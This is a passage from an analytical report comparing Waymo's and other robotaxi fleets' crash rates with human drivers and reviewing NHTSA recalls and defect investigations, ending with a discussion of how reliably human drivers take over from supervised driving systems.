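San Francisco strongly affects the result. Waymo's injury crash rate is similar there and in Phoenix, at 0.67 and 0.56 per million miles, but the human benchmark is 6.71 in San Francisco and only 1.95 in Phoenix. The Bay Area accounts for 30% of Waymo's miles but more than half of the injury crashes expected if humans had driven the same miles. In the other four areas together, Waymo's rate is about 73% below the human benchmark.

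### Intersections and rear-end crashes

The table gives Waymo's counts for several types of injury crash. The intervals treat the human benchmark as exact, so they reflect only chance variation in Waymo's counts.

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles colliding at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94–98% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% | 90–100% |
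| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| One vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |
| All injury crashes | 1,023 | 182 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Serious or fatal injury | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

The methods come from peer-reviewed work by Waymo's researchers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers the first 56.7 million miles and reports the largest reduction in crash rates at intersections.

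Intersection crashes are the closest these data come to measuring how the cars handle red lights. They also include crashes at stop signs, crashes during left turns, and crashes in which the other driver ran the light. Waymo had 15, or one per 18 million miles.

The crash rate understates the failure rate per situation, because a car that runs a red light usually hits nothing. Suppose Waymo's cars caused all 15 crashes by running red lights, and one such violation in 100 ends in an injury crash. The cars would have run about 1,500 red lights. If they met one red light a mile, that is one in 180,000, more than five times the illustrative target of one in a million. A fleet could therefore miss the target by a wide margin and still have far fewer intersection crashes than human drivers.

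The individual reports suggest that Waymo's cars do much better than that. Understanding AI reviewed 78 driverless Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in half of those the Waymo was standing at a stop sign or traffic light. The review lists several possible errors by Waymo's cars, but running a red light isn't among them. The fleet probably drove at least 100 million miles in that time. The zero-failure test then puts the rate of crashes of this severity caused by a Waymo running a red light below about one per 33 million miles.

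The weak point in that calculation is that Waymo writes the reports. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to classify crash reports from all driverless operators. In 26 crashes, the recorded contact points showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other party. The model classified only seven of them that way, apparently because it followed the operator's framing. Human readers may be less influenced by that framing, but they work from the same text.

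Rear-end crashes, the kind that unneeded braking would cause, show the smallest improvement. A few of the 78 crashes are consistent with such braking. In one, the Waymo had stopped because it detected "a potential nearby emergency vehicle", which may not have existed. But the total doesn't suggest that erratic braking makes people rear-end Waymo's cars more often than they rear-end each other.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the insurers' safety institute IIHS, found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did. They were hit from behind 40% less often, though the interval for that figure runs from 65% less to 3% more.

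### Independent checks and objections

Instead of using Waymo's correction for under-reporting, Teoh and colleagues read 736 crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police, ignoring the cost of the sensors. They found that 22% met this standard, including 64 crashes of driverless Waymos. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with an interval of 60% to 75%.

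For side-on and angled collisions, which mostly happen at junctions, Teoh and colleagues found a reduction of 61%, with an interval of 41% to 74%. Waymo's own estimate is 96%, and chance doesn't explain the difference. Teoh and colleagues included crashes without injuries, where Waymo's advantage is smaller, and their data stop at the end of 2024. They also used a different benchmark, in which the injury rate for human drivers in San Francisco is 1.27 per million miles, about a fifth of the human rate in Waymo's benchmark. The under-reporting correction accounts for some of that gap, and Waymo's weighting towards dense streets probably accounts for much of the rest. They also counted Waymo's injury crashes more strictly, and found a reduction of 76% in San Francisco, compared with Waymo's 90%. The size of Waymo's advantage depends on the benchmark, but it is large under both methods.

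Insurance claims provide a check that doesn't depend on police reports, and liability claims take some account of fault. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises the largest study, which the reinsurer Swiss Re did with Waymo. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than human drivers. Compared with people driving recent cars with modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so the age of human drivers' cars explains very little of the difference. The study isn't fully independent, because Waymo took part in it.

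Hawkins (2026) reported in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* that some safety advocates consider Waymo's data incomplete. One difficulty is that robotaxis often drive empty, so a crash has fewer people to injure. Teoh and colleagues found that 48% of the Waymos in the driverless crashes they studied were empty.

Jang estimated how much empty cars lower the injury count, using crashes from several operators that passed a severity threshold. Someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human-driven ones. When Jang counted only driverless cars with people aboard, the share rose to 44%, which closes about 42% of the gap. Applied to Waymo's 182 injury crashes, the same ratio would give about 284 if every car had been occupied, and the reduction in injury crashes would be 72% instead of 82%. This estimate is rough, since trips with passengers may differ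 in route, speed and time of day. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and crashes with an airbag deployment are also down 82%.

Another objection is that the average human driver is too easy a comparison, because the average includes people who are drunk, speeding or looking at a phone. In Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026), Teoh agrees that the absence of these faults helps explain Waymo's results. He adds that its cars "have never run off the road into trees". Waymo argues that all drivers are the right comparison for measuring its effect on current road safety. It would also like to compare its cars with sober, attentive drivers, but nobody records how many miles such people drive, so its advantage over them is unknown. It is probably smaller than its advantage over all drivers.

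The human benchmark also leaves out freeways, so easier roads distort the comparison less than they seem to. Quartz mentions analysts' concern that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped, and none of Waymo's five areas gets much snow. These restrictions don't undermine the comparison on the streets it covers, but they are a good reason not to expect an 82% reduction elsewhere. Some uncorrected differences may even make Waymo look worse. In Teoh and colleagues' data, 41% of its crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% for people. If its cars do more of their driving late at night, when human crash rates are higher, a benchmark that isn't corrected for time of day understates the human crash rate for comparable driving.

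Waymo also pools data from every software version it has used. It argues that recent miles dominate the total and that splitting the data by version would leave too few crashes to analyse. Its past figures partly support this, since the injury reduction was 82% both in Waymo's update at 170 million miles and when Waymo (2026) reported on 220 million in June. If the 100 million miles driven in the first half of 2026 had shown only a 60% reduction, the latest figure would be about 74%.

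A single software version is harder to judge. The fleet drove about 17 million miles a month in that period, enough for about 11 injury crashes at Waymo's usual rate. A month of crash data would probably reveal an update that doubled that rate, but almost certainly not one that made the cars worse at handling a situation they meet once in 10 million miles.

### What the mileage shows about deaths

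Kalra and Paddock used a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles for human driving. At that rate, human drivers covering Waymo's 271.3 million miles would have been involved in crashes that caused about three deaths. Waymo's cars have been in at least two fatal crashes.

The first crash happened in San Francisco in January 2025, as NBC Bay Area's Bigad Shaban reported. A speeding vehicle ran into a line of stopped cars that included an empty Waymo, and a passenger in one of the other cars died. The second happened in Tempe, Arizona, that September. According to Waymo's account, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, the Waymo was slowing to turn into a parking lot and yielding to a pedestrian when a motorcycle hit its rear corner. The rider fell into the next lane, where a car was coming, and later died.

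The difference between two deaths and three is far too small to support a conclusion. With two deaths in 271.3 million miles, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from 0.09 to 2.7 per 100 million miles, or from a twelfth of the human rate to about two and a half times that rate.

The figure of three is also not directly comparable with Waymo's two, because the national rate counts each death once, however many vehicles were in the crash, while Waymo's two are fatal crashes that involved its cars. Teoh and colleagues' data allow a better comparison. On non-freeway roads in Waymo's areas, human drivers were in fatal crashes 4,895 times in 222 billion miles, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's cars should have been in about six. If they were no safer than human drivers, the chance of two or fewer would be about 6%. This result is fairly encouraging, but it just misses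 the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and one more fatal crash would weaken it considerably.

The Waymo did not fail to brake for something in either case, so there are no known deaths from missed braking in 271.3 million miles. The zero-failure test then gives an upper bound of 1.1 such deaths per 100 million miles, which is no better than the human death rate from all causes.

Waymo accepts that it hasn't driven far enough to draw conclusions about deaths, and points to other evidence. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with Waymo's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. The test covers only the kinds of crashes that people have already had.

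Waymo's low count of serious injuries is more persuasive, although it depends on police reports. If Waymo can't get the report, it marks the severity as unknown and leaves the crash out of the count. Its published rates imply only one serious or fatal crash in the Phoenix area. Both the Tempe death and the Scottsdale crash, whose SUV driver went to hospital with serious injuries, happened there, so at least one of them isn't in the count. The police may have rated the Scottsdale injury as less severe, or Waymo may not have received the report. Even if two more crashes were added, Waymo would have five where 58 were expected, a reduction of 91%.

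There is now strong evidence that Waymo's cars do better than the average driver on injuries in the cities where they operate. For deaths, nobody yet knows whether autonomous vehicles are safer, as David Zipper argued about their safety in general in *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (January 2026).

### Tesla's robotaxis and Apollo Go

No other company's record allows a similar comparison. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), US operators have to report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo voluntarily reports its driverless mileage in enough detail to calculate a crash rate.

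Tesla has occasionally given totals for its robotaxis. In July 2026 its AI chief told investors that they had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). On Waymo's benchmark for Austin, average human drivers would have about 1.2 injury crashes over that distance, and about 29% of the time they would have none. So even if "notable" covers every injury, the claim is weak evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers.

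Tesla's crash reports have been hard to use. Understanding AI found two injury crashes in July 2025 and none from August to the following March, but Tesla had redacted nearly everything else, including the descriptions of what happened. At least one later report is readable. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* covers a car in Dallas that drove over a pothole at about 29 mph in September 2026, after which a passenger reportedly sought medical care. In July, Walford (2026) described another crash in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*. It was officially a collision under a remote operator, so it may reflect the performance of Tesla's staff more than that of its software.

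Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, counted eight crashes of the Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi, in its first two months of service. Calculating a crash rate would also require the miles driven, and judging whether the crashes matter would require their severity. A commentator who writes as Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, calculated that Tesla's robotaxi crashes were growing faster than its robotaxi mileage. That would be a bad sign, but small numbers of crashes fluctuate a lot, and the mileage is uncertain. Tesla's better-known claim, that FSD has far fewer major collisions than human drivers, is mainly about cars with a supervising driver, so it can't provide a crash rate for driverless ones.

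Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese company Baidu, announced in February 2026 that it had driven more than 118 million driverless miles, nearly half of Waymo's latest total. But the Chinese government publishes no crash data, and Steven Shladover, a researcher at Berkeley, told Understanding AI that censors remove posts about autonomous vehicles crashing. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Apollo Go is safer than Waymo or much less safe. During a failure in Wuhan in April, Apollo Go's cars stopped all over the city, some of them on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed.

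Jang partly made up for the missing mileage data by comparing the mix of crash types instead of crash rates. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was less than half as large for driverless vehicles as for human drivers, which is consistent with the low number of intersection crashes in Waymo's data. But a fleet with a reassuring mix could still crash often. Waymo accounts for at least 79% of the driverless crashes in the comparison, so the result is weak evidence about other companies' fleets.

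### How a good average can hide a repeatable failure

Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would change little even if its cars hit every fallen tree they met. At one tree per 10 million miles, they would have hit about 27. If each collision injured someone and added to the 182 injury crashes, the reduction would fall from 82% to 80%. If the cars hit the trees slowly and nobody was hurt, it would stay at 82%. Comparing single-vehicle crashes with the human benchmark wouldn't reveal much either, because people have so many of them by running off the road.

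At intersections alone, Waymo's cars had 389 fewer injury crashes than people would have had, which would outweigh the 27 trees many times over.

Injury counts leave out failures that hurt no one, as is usually the case when a car passes a stopped school bus or drives into a closed work zone. Because every car in a fleet runs the same software, they may all repeat the failure at other buses, whereas a human driver who misunderstands the school bus rule endangers the children on one route.

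After the IIHS study came out, Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state highway safety officials, said that people should judge the technology by data from millions of miles, "not by overreactions caused by a single viral video" (quoted in Smart Cities Dive). Adkins is right about the overall crash rate, which one incident barely affects. But if a video shows a driverless car passing a school bus and engineers can reproduce the mistake, the fleet has a fault that needs fixing, however low its crash rate is.

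## Recalls and defect investigations

In the United States, most public evidence of repeatable faults in self-driving systems comes from recalls and from NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation. These records can identify the exact junction and software release involved in a failure. But they almost never include how many times the same system handled the same situation correctly, so they are much more useful for finding a fault than for estimating how often it occurs.

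### How much evidence starts a case

NHTSA labels its cases by stage. A defect petition (DP) is a request from outside the agency. In a preliminary evaluation (PE), the agency gathers reports and questions the manufacturer. If it is still concerned, it moves on to an engineering analysis (EA), which can lead to a recall. A recall query (RQ) examines whether a recall's remedy worked. Opening a case at any of these stages does not mean NHTSA has found the car defective. Manufacturers can also decide on a recall themselves, as Waymo has done several times. Waymo owns its cars and fixes most faults with new software, so its recalls may not require taking the cars to a workshop.

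Some cases start with little evidence. In October 2026, NHTSA (2026) opened a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. The petition covers about 1,000 cars, and the petitioner supplied links to three videos. The videos can show three instances of speeding, but not how many school zones the cars drove through at the right speed.

A single event can be enough to prompt a recall. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo reached a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. Four days later, Waymo decided to recall all 3,791 of its driverless cars, according to its filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Because the cars share their software, another one in the same place would probably have done the same thing.

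Waymo's immediate remedy was to keep its cars away from such roads when flooding was likely, using weather rules and map changes. This narrowed the operational design domain but did not make the system stop for the water. Waymo was still developing a final remedy when it filed the report in May.

### Teslas and red lights

On 7 October 2025, NHTSA (2025) opened PE25012, an investigation into traffic violations by Teslas with Full Self-Driving engaged. It covers an estimated 2,882,566 cars, including every Tesla that has had the supervised version of the software or the earlier "beta". The agency had 58 reports, of which 44 were complaints to NHTSA and the rest crash reports and media stories. Fourteen of the reports involved crashes, which injured 23 people and killed nobody.

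Most of the reports describe cars entering the wrong lane, sometimes against oncoming traffic, or failing at red lights. In 18 complaints and one media report, a car allegedly didn't stop fully at a red light, didn't stay stopped until the light changed, or showed the driver the wrong signal on its screen. In six more cases, a Tesla drove into a junction on red and collided with other vehicles. Four of those crashes caused injuries.

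At least some of the cars in those six crashes seem to have come to a complete stop first. A car that stops at a red light has probably detected it, so the error is more likely to lie in a later step, such as treating another lane's green light as its own. NHTSA gives no cause. It is also examining whether the drivers had any warning, since a driver whose car has just stopped correctly has little reason to expect it to move off on red.

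Several incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland. To see why this matters, suppose the 25 red-light reports were failures scattered at random over the roughly 300,000 junctions with traffic lights in the United States. The chance that any two would share a junction is about

(25 × 24 / 2) / 300,000 = 1/1,000

Real traffic isn't spread so evenly, and the Maryland police's work with NHTSA may have brought more local incidents to light. Even so, chance is a poor explanation for the repeated incidents. NHTSA took them as a sign that the problem may be repeatable, and understood that Tesla had since addressed it at that intersection.

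It isn't clear how much that fix helps elsewhere. It could prevent failures at thousands of junctions if Tesla improved how its software matches lights to lanes, but if Tesla only corrected a map entry for Joppa, the next junction with a confusing layout will cause the same problem.

The reports can't be turned into a failure rate without knowing what share of failures drivers report. Tesla's fleet had driven 7 billion miles with the software by January 2026. If it had encountered 2 billion red lights by the time the case opened, 25 reports would be one per 80 million lights, far better than the illustrative target of one failure in a million. But a driver who brakes in time has little reason to write to a regulator. If drivers reported one failure in 1,000, the system failed once in 80,000 lights and missed the target by a wide margin; if they reported one in ten, it failed once in 8 million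 and easily met it.

The count of six crashes is probably more complete, because Tesla has to report crashes above a certain severity. Six is a small number for 2 billion lights, but it reflects the system and the supervising driver together, and the drivers prevented an unknown number of other crashes.

By 3 December, when NHTSA (2025) sent Tesla a request for information, the agency had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and four media reports. Complaints had risen by 18 in eight weeks. Some of the increase probably came from publicity about the investigation, so it does not show that the software was getting worse.

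Much of the request concerned data that the case lacked. NHTSA asked for:

- the miles driven with the system on and off, month by month
- the software version, map version and exact location for every incident
- incidents that Tesla had found through its own internal processes
- a timeline of each crash from 30 seconds before the first violation, with what the system perceived, whether that conflicted with its map, and what the driver did with the pedals
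- Tesla's view of whether an attentive driver could have intervened

NHTSA could use the mileage to calculate violations per mile and the locations to check whether other junctions resemble Joppa. Tesla's internal reports might be the most useful, because they could include failures that no driver complained about. NHTSA did not ask how many red lights the cars had met, so calculating a failure rate per situation would still require an estimate of that number. Tesla's answer was due on 19 January 2026.

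### Glare, dust and other poor visibility

NHTSA opened another Tesla case, PE24031, in October 2024, after four crashes in poor visibility. It covers about 2.4 million cars. On 18 March, NHTSA upgraded it to an engineering analysis, EA26002 (NHTSA, 2026). By then the agency had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal.

Tesla's system relies entirely on cameras. When glare or something in the air degrades the picture, the software is supposed to detect the problem and warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, it warned the driver only immediately before impact or not at all. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of those the system had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

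The fatal crash happened in November 2023. Tesla reported it in June 2024 and began work on a better detection system the next day. Tesla concluded from its analysis that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

Koopman wants cars to recognise when they have met something new. The systems in these crashes faced a much easier version of that problem, which was to recognise that they couldn't see well. NHTSA describes the conditions, which include glare from a low sun, as common.

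The case also gives reason to doubt crash counts, which are usually the most reliable numbers in a defect investigation. Tesla said that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently. NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting for part of the period.

### Complaints about unneeded braking

NHTSA's main investigation of phantom braking in Teslas, PE22002, ran from February 2022 to July 2026. It covered about 416,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years. NHTSA opened it after receiving 354 complaints in nine months about cars braking unexpectedly, often at highway speed and sometimes repeatedly during one drive.

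If each car drove 1,000 miles a month for all nine months, owners filed one complaint per 10.6 million miles. At that rate, the cars met the illustrative limit of one false stop per 100,000 miles only if owners complained about at least one false stop in 106. That would be quite a high share for an event that usually ends when the driver presses the accelerator.

Changes in complaint numbers are just as hard to interpret. Complaints may fall because a software update reduces unwanted braking, but also because owners get used to it, learn where it happens, or stop using the feature. They can rise because owners learn from a news story where to complain. A falling count or a closed investigation would not establish that the failure rate is low.

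Complaints also depend on what drivers can notice. Unneeded braking is obvious to everyone in the car, but missed braking often goes unnoticed because a careful driver brakes before it is clear whether the system was going to. Comparing the two kinds of complaint would therefore tend to make missed braking look rarer than it is. Some complaints about unneeded braking will also concern reasonable stops, such as one for an empty bag that looks solid.

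When a car brakes needlessly and the driver behind fails to stop, the crash report may describe only a rear-end collision. An investigator would need the car's own data to tell whether there was any reason to brake.

### Waymo and closed freeway lanes

In Phoenix, one Waymo car on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway construction zones. Waymo restricted its freeway driving until it had introduced measures to make its cars more aware of closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane and entered an active work zone.

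The company restricted freeway driving again the next day. In June it recalled all 3,871 cars that could drive on freeways without a driver, and described these events in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The filing's 13 entries cover only three dates. When seven cars with the same software make the same mistake on one day, that is good evidence that the mistake is repeatable, but it provides much less evidence about the failure rate than seven separate failures would.

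Waymo gave two causes, which would need separate fixes. The software sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone, and it sometimes put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, which could lead it to choose the closed lane as the safer option.

The June software addressed both. It improved the recognition of freeway construction zones, gave them higher priority relative to other hazards, and made the car slow down when it might be in one. Waymo also improved how its cars respond to emergency vehicles in these zones. Apart from the software changes, Waymo got better at identifying planned closures and let remote staff do more if a car entered one.

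Waymo began installing the software on 16 June and began resuming freeway driving on 25 June. That was too soon for ordinary driving to show whether the fix had worked. Entries had occurred on three dates in 38 days. By the zero-failure test, the fleet would have needed about 38 days of similar driving without an entry to show, at 95% confidence, that entries had become less frequent. Waymo must have relied mainly on other evidence, such as simulation or closed-course tests.

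The failure recurred in the autumn. The new recall documents list eight closed-lane incidents involving Waymo's cars between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). On 5 November, three cars entered a construction closure on Route 101, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). A day later, a Waymo tried to overtake highway patrol officers who were driving slowly across Interstate 280 in San Francisco to hold back traffic. It went briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way.

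That makes 11 incidents in 40 days, compared with 13 entries in 38 days before the fix. We can't tell from these counts whether the fix helped, because they leave out the closed lanes that the cars passed correctly. Waymo had restricted freeway driving for part of the spring, and its cars may have covered many more freeway miles in the autumn. If they met four times as many closures in the autumn, the failure rate fell by almost 80%.

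On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways without waiting for an incident rate, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the department objected because cars kept entering active construction zones despite corrective actions and restrictions. Waymo pointed out that there were no injuries or collisions on Route 101. Both positions are reasonable. A closed lane is often empty for long stretches, so most entries will end harmlessly, but road workers rely on the closure to keep traffic away from them.

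California's freeway ban will stay in place until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) explains that the ban applies to both Waymo's driverless testing permit and its permit to carry the public. Waymo therefore can't use driverless test runs on those freeways to show that its next fix works. It also suspended freeway rides elsewhere. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five areas where Waymo had allowed freeway driving, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

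Waymo filed a new recall of 4,488 cars on 19 November over closed freeway lanes. It attributed the incidents to "unusual circumstances" and was still working on a remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo didn't explain in its statement why the June software fell short.

The wording of the two recalls may explain why the June fix wasn't enough. In June, Waymo described the defect as entering construction zones. In November, it described cars entering closed lanes and continuing to drive in them. Road crews can close a lane with cones, signs or a parked truck, and the police can close a whole freeway for a few minutes with two moving cars. Software that has become better at recognising cones won't necessarily recognise a closure made by moving cars. Each fix may therefore cover fewer situations than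 Waymo hoped, which is the difficulty with patching a long tail of rare situations. Alternatively, a later update may have undone part of the June fix.

Waymo filed a second recall the same day, for intersections where police officers or other emergency personnel direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision involving a Waymo that had been obeying an officer until something briefly blocked its view of the officer. A human driver would normally assume the last instruction still applied. Waymo had already finished updating its cars on 6 November. Its only remedy so far for closed freeway lanes is to keep the cars off freeways.

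### Waymo and school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, and wait until the bus signals that they can go. A robotaxi fleet encounters this situation every school day. School buses are large and brightly coloured, and their signals are standard.

Waymo's school-bus failure started with a September 2025 software release that changed how its cars predicted other road users' behavior. The company had designed the cars to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. With the new predictions, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on to clear the road while the stop arm was still out.

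According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the first known case was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then carried on. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, and the company sent corrected software to its cars between 5 and 17 November. In December, after its Safety Board had looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, Waymo formally recalled 3,067 cars. It knew of 12 police citations related to the fault and no collisions.

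Waymo says the fault appeared only with that release, although the feature for avoiding priority vehicles was older. An update to something else had therefore made the system worse at a common situation, and the problem was discovered only through real encounters with school buses.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo cars over school bus safety violations, and it announced the query three days later. Most of the incidents it had identified took place after Waymo said its software fix was complete, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The agency is examining whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later violations. The total number of incidents is redacted in the public version of its filing, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After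 the Software Fix* (2026).

The fix may have greatly reduced violations even though most of them came after it, because the period after the fix was much longer. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished replacing it, and about 37 school weeks followed before NHTSA opened the query. If the cars committed one violation a week until the fix, and the fix then prevented 70% of them, there would have been nine violations before it and about 11 after it.

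Schools in Austin recorded 19 of the violations, and schools in Atlanta recorded six (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*). Wired reported in March 2026 that Austin's school district had also tried to help Waymo with the problem. The conditions for a lasting fix were about as good as they could be, because Waymo knew the situation, had found a specific cause, and could get help from people who run school buses.

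Waymo replies that it has had no school-bus citations since March. In autumn 2025 it received 12 in about seven weeks. At that rate it would have received about 34 in the roughly 20 school weeks from April to early November 2026. If it received none, the zero-failure test implies that the citation rate fell by more than 90%. This assumes police were as ready to issue citations as before, and a citation requires somebody to see or film the violation. The first fix may well have been incomplete and later changes more successful, but the improvement took months.

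NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board are both investigating a January 2026 collision in which a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica. Investigators have to reconstruct the collision to find out whether it reveals a fault or was unavoidable, because there is no series of similar events to compare it with.

### Which failures were rare events

Most of these failures happened in situations that drivers meet routinely.

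| Failure | How often drivers meet the situation | Where the error seems to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla enters a junction on red | Many times a day in a city | Probably interpretation or decision, at least when the car stopped first |
| Tesla doesn't recognise poor visibility | Often, especially with low sun | Detection, and recognising its limits |
| Tesla brakes needlessly | On any road, since nothing has to be there | Unclear from complaints alone |
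| Waymo enters a closed freeway lane | Often, though layouts vary | Interpretation and decision |
| Waymo passes a stopped school bus | On school days | Prediction and decision |
| Waymo stops following an officer it can't see | Occasionally | Probably interpretation |
| Waymo continues towards flood water | Rarely, mostly in storms | Decision |

The flooded road is the only clear example of a rare event. The hidden officer and the police roadblock come close, because they combine familiar things in an unusual way. Red lights, school buses, low sun and roadworks are everyday situations that the systems did not always handle correctly, though they may have done so in the great majority of cases.

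In several cases the car detected what it needed to and then did the wrong thing, so better sensors would not have prevented the failure. The Waymo slowed for the flood, others stopped for the school buses, and at least some of the Teslas stopped at the red light. In two of Waymo's cases, a sensible aim, such as staying out of a bus's way, overrode a more important one. Such aims can conflict in a great many ways, even when each situation looks routine, so a car can have trouble with common objects for much the same reason it has trouble with rare ones.

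Rare events may matter as much as everyday ones, but they are harder to detect through defect cases, which usually depend on a pattern of repeated failures. A fault at red lights can produce dozens of complaints within a year. An equally serious fault that makes a car hit a fallen tree may produce one crash report, and years may pass before the next. Investigators would probably find the red-light fault long before the other, even if both eventually caused the same number of deaths.

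## How reliably a person in the car takes over

In six of the crashes in NHTSA's red-light investigation, a Tesla drove into a junction on red although a driver was responsible for stopping it. The safety of a supervised system depends on how often it mishandles a braking situation and how often the driver fails to correct the mistake.

### How a better system can make a worse pair

If the system fails in a share f of braking situations, and the driver misses a share m of those failures, the two together fail in a share

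f × m

of all situations. In the earlier example, f was one in 10,000 and m was 1%, so the pair failed once in a million situations. Suppose the company then improves the system until it fails once in 50,000. The driver now sees far fewer failures, relaxes, and catches only 90%. The pair fails once in 500,000 situations, twice as often as before, although the system is five times better. The improvement makes the pair safer only if the driver still catches more than 95% of failures.

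Koopman and Osyk (2019) applied this reasoning to test drivers in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, and it applies equally to owners. They argue that a company needs a pattern of failures that a person can supervise, not necessarily the lowest failure rate. When a system fails every few minutes, the driver expects trouble and stays ready. When it fails rarely, the driver's attention drifts, but the failures are still frequent enough to be dangerous. Koopman calls this the "valley of degraded supervision". Beyond the valley, failures are so rare that even an inattentive driver is enough. The table shows such a valley with invented figures.

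| System alone fails once in | Driver catches | Pair fails once in |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 situations | 99% | 1 million |
| 50,000 | 90% | 500,000 |
| 200,000 | 50% | 400,000 |
| 2 million | 20% | 2.5 million |

Koopman's curves are hypothetical too, so the depth of the valley for a real system is still unknown. But a company that tracks only the left-hand column will see steady progress and may relax its supervision when it should tighten it.

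The driver's miss rate also differs from one situation to another. Suppose nine in ten of the system's failures happen at red lights, where the driver catches 99.9% of them, and the rest involve rare obstacles, such as a dark tree trunk around a bend, where the driver catches half. The driver then misses about 5% of all failures, and rare obstacles account for about 98% of those misses. Low sun makes this worse because it can blind the camera and the driver at the same time.

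The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, about industrial plants where operators monitored automatic controls. Designers automate because they consider people unreliable, but leave operators the tasks they can't work out how to automate. Operators then get little practice, yet have to step in when something has gone wrong, which takes more skill than normal operation. Bainbridge also cited evidence that even motivated people can't monitor effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. She concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person to step in, may require the most investment in training operators. Airlines can give pilots this training in simulators, but car owners rarely get anything comparable.

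### How fast drivers respond

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 experiments with a total of 4,556 participants. Take-over time was the time from an alert or a critical event to the moment the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The overall average was 2.72 seconds, but averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Much of this variation depends on urgency. The average was 2.25 seconds in urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in non-urgent ones, so the overall average doesn't measure how fast people can respond.

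For Level 2 systems, the average was 2.14 seconds. Take the earlier example of a tree that comes into view 200 feet ahead of a car travelling at 40 mph. A driver who brakes at 0.7 g has about 2.1 seconds to start braking. A driver who takes 2.14 seconds would reach the tree at about 6 mph, which is a minor crash. Holding a phone or another device added 1.33 seconds on average, and with that delay the car would hit the tree at 40 mph before the driver touched the brake. (This sum is rough, since most of the data come from higher levels of automation.)

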